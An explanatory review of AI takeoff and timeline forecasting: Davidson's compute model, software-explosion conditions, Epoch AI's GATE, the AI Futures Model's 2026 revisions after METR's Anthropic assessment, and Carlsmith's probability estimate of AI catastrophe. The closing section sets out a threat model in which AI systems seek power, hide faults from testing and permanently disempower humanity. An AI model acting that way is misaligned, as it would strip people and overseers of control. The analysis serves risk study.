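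A Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 runs gave a median takeoff of 2.9 years and an 80 per cent range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median was below the best guess of 5 years partly because Davidson redrew any run that implied AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or 5 per cent of research and development. This removed many of the large gaps. His personal range was wider, from about four months to 20 years, to allow for sudden jumps in ability and delays that the model leaves out.

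Davidson also varied the inputs one at a time. The training requirement had the most effect on the length of takeoff, followed by the gap, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. He then reran the simulation with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, while the median takeoff shortened only from 2.9 years to 1.7.

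These tests could not reveal an odd structural assumption in the model's code, which calculates the requirements for low levels of automation from the requirement for full automation and the gap between full and 20 per cent automation. Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need 10^39 FLOP but still thinks that 10^32 is enough for 20 per cent of tasks. The user has to widen the gap to 7 orders of magnitude, and the code then lowers the requirement for 5 per cent automation by a factor of about 12, although nothing about the hardest tasks should make the easiest ones easier. As a result, in the model, investors notice AI's potential about two and a half years sooner.

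### The 2025 rerun

In Crox's rerun, which moved full automation to around 2030, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. Alexander's review for Astral Codex Ten draws on the same exercise but gives 10.7-fold and 3.6-fold. The table breaks these totals into their parts, with the original model's figures rounded, and adds a simplified calculation of how long it would take to cross a gap of 4 orders of magnitude at each rate.

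| Yearly growth | Raw computing power | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, according to Crox | 2.0 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 10.1 |
| Assumed, according to Alexander | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Measured, according to Alexander | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Measured, according to Crox | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3.7 |

The two measured totals differ only in raw computing power. Crox used the low end of Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4- to 5-fold a year, while Alexander multiplied separate figures for spending, prices and the length of training runs. The assumed totals differ more because growth in Davidson's model changes over time. Crox's 2.5-fold is the rate before investors recognise AI's potential, under the interactive version's starting settings. For growth after that point, Davidson's simple calculation starts at 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year.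 Actual growth was well above all these rates.

Data collected since 2023 bear on some of the model's inputs but not on others.

| Quantity | Davidson's value | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending and fall in hardware prices | Similar to Cotra's | Close to the measured rates |
| Algorithmic progress | About 1.3-fold a year | About 3-fold, with wide error bars |
| Training requirement | 10^36 FLOP | Indirect; Crox argued for 2 × 10^32 |
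| Gap from 20 per cent to full automation | 4 orders of magnitude | None |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | Estimates from research done by people |
| Length of takeoff | Median of about 3 years | None |

Davidson had warned that a less cautious figure for algorithmic progress would bring full automation 2 to 5 years closer, so the direction of that error should not have surprised his readers. In the rerun, AI reaches 20 per cent automation in 2026 and full automation in 2028, compared with 2036 and 2040 originally. This shorter takeoff is also an output of the model, and it can't be checked against observation until takeoff starts. Even then, people may not agree on when it started, because most of Davidson's measures of AI's ability are hard to observe directly, as he notes in the full *Takeoff speeds report*.

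The rerun's scenarios for AI research can already be checked against early evidence. In the aggressive scenario, AI automated every task by the end of 2026. That has not happened. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. In the central scenario, AI could automate at least 20 per cent of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. A reader who discussed the original model in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* had lowered the training requirement to 3 × 10^29 FLOP and got 32 per cent for 2026. Anthropic reports that AI did about 1 per cent of its research and development work under only high-level supervision in early 2026, and 26 per cent in August.

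That figure is close to both forecasts, but it comes from one company and doesn't weight tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. If it is roughly comparable, it is evidence against the requirement of 10^36. Crox put the best systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Growing 12-fold a year for two years brings that to 1.4 × 10^29, still 700 times less than the original model requires for 20 per cent of the economy's tasks. However, Davidson assumed that research would be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which could explain part of the difference.

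### When software alone could cause an explosion

In Davidson's full model, developers also buy more and better chips. A more demanding case keeps hardware fixed and asks whether software could still improve faster and faster. Economists describe research with an equation of this form:

g = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software, g is its growth rate and R is the amount of research effort. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. Kannegieter, who argued for later dates in a review of Davidson's report, expected this duplication to persist because rival companies would not pool their AI researchers.

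Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

g = k × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^(β − λ). The table shows the effect when β is 1 and the first doubling takes one month.

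| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 months |
| 1.9 | 46% shorter | 2.2 months |

An r above 1 is therefore enough for acceleration, but how strong the acceleration is also depends on β. If β were 0.3 instead of 1, an r of 1.2 would make each doubling only 4 per cent shorter than the one before, and ten doublings would take 8.4 months.

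Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates on a logarithmic scale. Effort is hard to measure, and the estimate of r is sensitive to it. In the rerun, Crox kept Davidson's r of 1.25 and assumed that effort grew 2.4-fold a year, which reproduces threefold algorithmic progress because 2.4^1.25 is about 3. If effort grew 1.7-fold, the same progress implies an r of 2.1, and if it grew threefold, r is exactly 1. The estimate also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. At Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, Crox's figure for effort would give an r of 2.6.

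Most published central estimates are above 1, but the wider ranges extend below it. In its documentation for a later model, Epoch AI cites a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues that found values between 0.5 and 3 for different kinds of software. Epoch AI also gives Davidson's underlying range as about 0.8 to 5. Davidson settled on 1.25 after halving a higher estimate, and the reader who ran his model with the lower requirement preferred 2.5. Chan and colleagues report newer work by Ho and Whitfill that gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, each with substantial uncertainty.

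Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if r held steady and nothing else slowed it. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the answer varies within the central estimates of r. It assumes that software initially improves threefold a year, β is 1, and full automation brings no immediate jump in research effort. The tenfold speed-up then takes 0.9 / ((r − 1) × ln 3) years, which is eleven months for an r of 1.9 and just over four years for an r of 1.2.

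The acceleration also has a limit. Davidson considered an improvement of about 12 orders of magnitude possible, which would take the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP down to the 10^24 that a human brain performs while growing up. Training time is another constraint, because a run can take three months or more, while the doublings in the table soon take less than a month. Developers might avoid retraining by repeatedly improving an existing model, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much improvement that would allow. Davidson's model leaves out the retraining delay, so its AI researchers benefit from each improvement immediately.

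### Whether research would run short of computing power

AIs that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If the hardware is fixed, better software multiplies these AI researchers but adds no chips. The dispute is about whether more thinking can make up for too few experiments, for example if the AIs choose and design their experiments better.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, thought can replace computing power well enough that the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps effective research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in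 that case a constant human workforce could cause one too. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

The case of σ equal to 1 is less clear-cut. Research effort then depends on computing power with a weight γ and on labour with a weight 1 − γ, and the condition becomes

r > 1 / (1 − γ)

If computing power has a weight of 0.4, r has to exceed 1.67. The lower part of the range from 1.2 to 1.9 would then fail the test, although the whole range passes when only labour matters.

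To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so the way the companies changed their spending in response shows how far they treated the two as interchangeable. In the first specification, where the input is raw computing power, σ was 2.58. The companies had shifted heavily towards computing, which suggests that computing and labour can replace each other.

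The second specification counts experiments close to the size of the leading models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. This specification gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. Both specifications use the same 27 observations, but the first result leaves a software explosion possible and the second almost rules it out.

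Neither result settles the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing used for research, so they relied on one report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. The second specification uses that ratio as the number of leading-scale experiments, so it treats one of its two inputs as constant for a decade. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The first specification uses raw computing power instead. If that were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero.

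A better answer requires knowing whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, which suggests that a small experiment can make a good idea look much less useful than it is. But researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI systems that do research might get better at this. Whitfill and Wu's equations hold this skill constant. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and want companies to report how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

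Some more recent models leave out shortages of computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the conditions under which AI can replace human thinking in research and explicitly excludes shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it doesn't show that its conditions are sufficient for an explosion. Such shortages may already have a small effect. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, partly because engineering is only some of the labour and partly because progress also needs computing power.

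### Epoch AI's model of the whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the feedback loop as part of the world economy. Investment pays for chips and for research into hardware and software, which together increase effective compute. More effective compute automates more tasks and runs more AI workers, which raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. The model sets each year's investment to maximise the lifetime welfare of a typical household.

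GATE starts in 2025, with the largest training run at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and about 10 per cent of tasks automated. In the model, full automation requires 10^36.5 FLOP of effective compute, a figure Epoch AI based on Cotra's report. The gap between the two compute figures is 10.8 orders of magnitude. Going from 20 to 100 per cent automation takes the last 55 per cent of that gap, or about 6 orders of magnitude, compared with 4 in Davidson's model.

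In a simplified calculation with GATE's default inputs, at least 4.3 orders of magnitude of the progress needed for full automation must come from more and better chips. Letting AI think for longer is worth up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training, and software can improve by at most 4 because GATE caps the total gain at 10,000-fold. GATE uses the same software returns as Davidson, 1.25, yet on its default settings software alone cannot reach full automation. In Crox's rerun of Davidson's model, software improves by 6 to 7 orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. Most of this disagreement comes from the cap. Epoch AI calls it highly speculative and allows it to range from 2 to 12 orders of magnitude, and at 12 chips would not have to contribute anything.

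Bottlenecks make automating the last tasks especially valuable. GATE's default ρ is −0.65, slightly more restrictive than Davidson's. With unlimited AI workers, total effective labour rises at most 5.8-fold when half of all tasks are automated, and at most about 350-fold when 90 per cent are. Economic output rises by less because it also requires buildings, machines and other capital. Most of the growth in such a model therefore comes late, and when it comes depends on the training requirement.

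In Epoch AI's experience, the inputs that matter most include the training requirement, the share of the distance over which automation happens, and the returns to hardware and software research. The plausible range for the training requirement runs from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, which would take almost eight years to cross at the measured growth rate of 10.7-fold a year. The default also seems to mix two baselines, because Cotra estimated the requirement for 2020 algorithms while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025. Five years of threefold annual algorithmic progress amounts to 2.4 orders of magnitude, so the default distance may be too long by that amount.

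GATE's starting rate for algorithmic progress is 70 per cent a year, compared with a measured rate of 200 per cent. Epoch AI chose a low figure because it expected slower progress than on narrow benchmarks, which is also why Cotra lowered hers.

Some of GATE's other defaults tend to speed up change. Investors are certain that AI will eventually automate every task, and workers move freely to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. Investment in the first simulated years can therefore be far from what companies actually spend. Users can make investors uncertain, which slows investment, automation and growth, or prevent workers from moving at all.

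Epoch AI presents the results as conditional on these inputs, not as its own forecasts, and trusts the general patterns more than the numbers. It also warns that GATE's predictions are probably poor near and after full automation. Once AI can do every task, the simulated economy stops training new models, because training in GATE only serves to automate more tasks.

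## Forecasting from the speed-up AI already gives AI research

Takeoff models mostly concern a time when AI does all the research. By 2026 AI was doing part of it, so forecasters could start from the speed-up it already gave. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. Coding uplift covers only programming, while labour uplift covers everything a researcher does. Overall progress usually speeds up by less than either.

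The AI Futures Model, which replaced the *AI 2027* timelines model in December 2025, now relies on these quantities. Its authors revised their forecasts three times in 2026, the last time after an outside assessment of Anthropic implied a much larger speed-up than they had predicted.

### Four versions in a year

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers, and simulates how soon the company will reach that level. The first version based the requirement on METR's time horizons. It put full coding automation three to five years later than the team's earlier model had, largely because the team now assumed smaller speed-ups to AI research in the years before full automation. Replying to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, one author was eager for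 "good real-world data" on those speed-ups to compare with the model's predictions.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) kept the model's structure but changed its inputs. New METR data led Kokotajlo to shorten the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simplified exponential version that starts from a one-hour horizon, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time brings the Automated Coder's arrival 19 months closer, and his lower threshold brings it another 6 months closer.

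The August version changed the model's structure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added coding uplift and company revenue as alternative ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, and each author chose how to weight the three methods. The model also began to allow for the training needed before a software improvement takes effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The medians moved by only about half a year.

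In November the team kept the model and its parameter ranges, but discarded the simulated runs that did not match METR's new figures.

| Version | What changed | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Structure, and lower assumed speed-ups | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Data and parameters | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Structure, with some parameters | November 2027 | January 2030 |
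| November 2026 | Data, used to select runs | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

The medians in the first three rows are for the Automated Coder. The November row is for a more advanced milestone, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human researchers, so the last revision is larger than it looks in the table.

### The three-parameter uplift model

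Alongside the August version, the team published a much simpler model that gives similar results. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI adds, grows exponentially. The wait is

T = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

where U is today's coding uplift, U* is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and d is the time in which uplift minus 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's medians were 2x for today's uplift, 5 months for the doubling time and 20x for the target. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

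| Uplift today | Doubling time | Target | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The second row uses Anthropic's staff surveys. The third and fourth use the two ends of a range from a METR experiment, and the last uses the target that the full AI Futures Model implies. Raising the target from 20x to 32x adds less than four months, so the forecast depends much more on today's uplift and how fast it is growing.

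The formula is most sensitive when the speed-up from AI is small. The extra speed at 1.2x is five times the extra speed at 1.04x, and this difference changes the forecast by almost a year. But 1.04x means AI saves 4 per cent of the working day and 1.2x means it saves 17 per cent, and a programmer would struggle to tell which was happening.

The doubling time also comes mainly from surveys. Anthropic's staff reported a coding uplift of 1.25x and, seven months later, 4x. The extra speed therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

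The team expected staff to exaggerate, but pointed out that this would distort the doubling time only if the exaggeration was growing. That holds if staff always overstate the extra speed by the same proportion, but they may not. If true uplift rose from 1.25x to 2x while the reported figure rose to 4x, the extra speed doubled only twice in those seven months. Even constant exaggeration makes the starting value too high. If the real figure today is 2x rather than 4x, the forecast date is 1.6 doubling times later.

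### Why self-reported uplift is weak evidence

Nobody has a good controlled measurement to check the surveys against. In a trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent (METR, 2026). METR started a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the experiment probably missed the people who gained most from AI. Lower pay also changed who took part, and the recorded times meant little for developers who ran several AI agents at once. The August forecast used this experiment's estimated speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x as close to a lower bound.

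METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and said its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says the survey behind the 4x productivity figure was informal and tilted towards heavy users. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wanted to know what Anthropic had asked its staff and how long they had spent answering.

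By October 2026 the reported speed-up had reached 12x, a figure from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to report how much the latest model sped up their work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that asking for a multiple inflates the answers, since few people who choose "12x" would call themselves 1,100 per cent more productive. He also admits that a single good day can easily mislead. With AI, he wrote a review in eight hours that would otherwise have taken him a working week, a fivefold speed-up, but most of his work is not like that.

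Output figures don't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity, but they require other assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies an uplift above 2x for researchers as a whole, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree, and the condition is hard to meet because AI can easily produce long-winded code.

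### Whether three matching methods were independent

In August, Kokotajlo's forecasts from time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He took this as some reason for more confidence, especially as he had guessed the parameters without working out the results and so could not have matched them deliberately. The authors conceded that they might still have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and disclosed that Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before choosing his uplift parameters.

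The three methods use partly independent evidence. METR times people on tasks, companies count their revenue, and staff estimate their own speed, so a fault in METR's tasks would not change Anthropic's sales. But each method only estimates the effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The same simulation converts each estimate into a date, so an error in its growth rate would move all three dates in the same direction.

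The thresholds are a second shared weakness. Kokotajlo had to guess what time horizon, uplift and revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone, and he already had a view on how close the milestone was. In a simplified calculation, making the threshold ten times larger adds 13 months to the time-horizon method at a four-month doubling time, 17 months to the uplift method if the extra speed must be ten times larger, and 14 to 17 months to the revenue method at the five- to sevenfold yearly growth the team assumed. Setting all three thresholds ten times too low would therefore produce three dates that agree but are all more than a year early.

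The three authors' overall forecasts drew on the same methods, but their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Forecasts varied more between forecasters than between methods, as one would expect if the agreement between methods came largely from one person's judgement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the kind of data the team had been waiting for. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

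METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI capabilities index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

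The interval covers noise in the scores but not the choice of analysis, which moves the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who saw only the public models could still argue for a single jump followed by normal growth.

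Estimating how much of the acceleration AI caused depends on judgement. METR guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration was due to AI, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

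Readers can check little of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. The redactions included METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff were unsure how to combine it.

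Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of that report Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The agreement is only partial confirmation, because both estimates use Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

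### The test of the model

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's figures into a speed-up of 1.7x due to AI. A simplified version of the conversion multiplies the extra speed by AI's share of it:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Less than three months earlier, the team had published forecasts of this speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, gave a probability under 4 per cent to a speed-up of at least 1.7x in November 2026. In December 2025 the team had lowered its estimates of the speed-up before full automation, which made its forecast dates years later. If METR is right, the team lowered those estimates too far.

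How badly the model failed depends on which of METR's numbers one uses.

| Overall speed-up | Share due to AI | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9, main estimate | 80% | 1.7 |
| 1.9, main estimate | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.4, all developers included | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.1, lowest analysis choice | 80% | 1.1 |
| 2.9, highest analysis choice | 80% | 2.5 |

Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. If all developers were included, the result would be at the top of his range and hardly surprising.

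A forecaster who gave a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7x should raise it according to how strong the new evidence is. Suppose METR's findings are ten times as likely if the true speed-up is at least 1.7x as if it is lower. The probability then rises from 4 to 29 per cent. It passes 50 per cent only if the findings are more than 24 times as likely. The ratio of ten is invented. METR's public range of 1.3 to 3 suggests a modest ratio, although the redacted evidence may justify a higher one. The 4 per cent also came from the model alone, and the people who built it could reasonably start higher because they knew the model might be wrong.

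### The team's move to 2027

The team revised its forecasts within a week. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given a 50 per cent chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After the revision, the whole team thought it likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher.

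| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
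| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that software alone can cause an explosion | During 2027 |
| Keep the runs of the AI Futures Model that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These results are no more independent than the three in August. Most of them depend on data from Anthropic, and two use staff reports of uplift, either directly or in one variant. The last method also treats METR's uncertain figure as a fact and keeps only runs from the far end of the model's predictions, where the authors had the least reason to trust the model. In the typical run it kept, AI already matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because many of the runs it had kept had grown faster than that.

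The team considered whether the model failed because of wrong parameters or wrong structure, and reached no firm conclusion. One leading explanation was that AI's coding ability was already close to the Automated Coder level. Better research taste than expected would also produce the same speed-up. These explanations imply different futures, since the speed-up from coding help can't grow much further once AI writes nearly all the code, but taste could keep improving.

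The new figure also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that overall progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts pointed out that the paper's estimate of uplift was only 17 per cent of the predicted level. AI improved a great deal in those nine months, but such a large change in the estimates also shows that nobody could measure uplift well.

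### Reservations about the new dates

Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He changed his mind mainly because METR had ruled out training compute as a cause but not computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to trend speeds up overall progress 1.24-fold with no change in uplift. Dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5x for everything else. Some of this disagreement is about what to attribute to AI, however, because if Anthropic increased computing power for experiments in response to AI making its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too.

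Tadepalli's other main argument estimates uplift from what people would give up to keep AI. In Greenblatt's model, AI has to make researchers about seven times faster to speed up overall progress 1.6-fold. By Tadepalli's calculation, a company with that much uplift would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than lose its best AI. His figures fit a rule in which a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so a fiftieth of the staff works at about a seventh of the speed. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that frontier AI was worth 40 per cent of headcount. Under the same rule, the remaining 60 per cent would work at 77 per cent of the original speed, which implies that AI makes researchers 1.3 times as fast. That would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent.

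The OpenAI comparison probably understates the total speed-up from AI, because it asked researchers to choose between frontier AI and the older GPT-5.2, not between AI and no AI. It also covers a different company. But 1.3x and the Slack polls' 12x are too far apart for both to be good measures of the same thing. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is somewhat larger than the OpenAI survey implies.

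Google DeepMind's recovery is also hard to explain if AI uplift already decides which company leads. Its new Gemini models caught up with rivals' public models, even though its results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind may still be behind on internal models.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts much shorter timelines but is less bullish than the AI Futures team about an intelligence explosion. He splits the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better AI. METR's figures made him much more confident in the first link and slightly more confident in the other two. Faster progress without faster growth in training compute counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but it does not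 test the milder view that a chip shortage will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson also adds a caveat about non-AI inputs such as hiring and experiment compute. If those grew unusually fast, as Tadepalli suspects, the case for a stronger loop is weaker.

Mowshowitz thought the shift towards earlier dates was right but overdue, because Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He worries that some people are overreacting to a few points on one graph.

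Forecasting the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field requires separate evidence. The AI Futures Model treats this step as another stage of AI research, so a faster start also brings the later milestones closer. People with longer timelines expect delays at this step, for example because AI needs data from fields where results are slow to collect or hard to judge. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at one AI company, and Tadepalli argues that its findings should not change the minds of people who expect those delays.

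## Multiplying probabilities to estimate the risk of catastrophe

The models discussed so far estimate when AI will reach a given level, or how fast it will then improve. Planners also need to know how likely AI is to cause a disaster, and the usual way to calculate this is to multiply probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied six probabilities and got about a 5 per cent chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had also asked for Cotra's report.

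### The six steps

The argument is about AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

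| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
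| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith took the first number from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other work at Open Philanthropy, and did not argue for it in the report. He found the third step hard to judge. Developers select systems that score well on measurable behaviour but don't directly control their goals, so faults can stay hidden. He expected ordinary testing to expose many of them. The fourth step has a higher probability because the first three already describe a world in which dangerous systems are tempting to deploy. The fifth has a lower one because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the permanent loss of human control.

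In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate of the total was now above 10 per cent, but he gave no new values for the steps. Raising both of the 40 per cent steps to 56 per cent would bring the total to just over 10 per cent. Lowering all six steps by a fifth reduces the total to 1.3 per cent, and raising them all by a fifth, with the last capped at 100 per cent, increases it to about 13 per cent.

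Cutting any step's probability by a fifth cuts the product by a fifth, so varying each step by the same percentage does not show which one matters most. The steps differ in how wrong their estimates can be. The 95 per cent estimate can hardly rise, whereas each 40 per cent estimate could be too low by a factor of up to 2.5. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, he got totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent. If all six steps were equally likely, those totals would require about 46 and 86 per cent per step. He also reports that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

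### What other people put at each step

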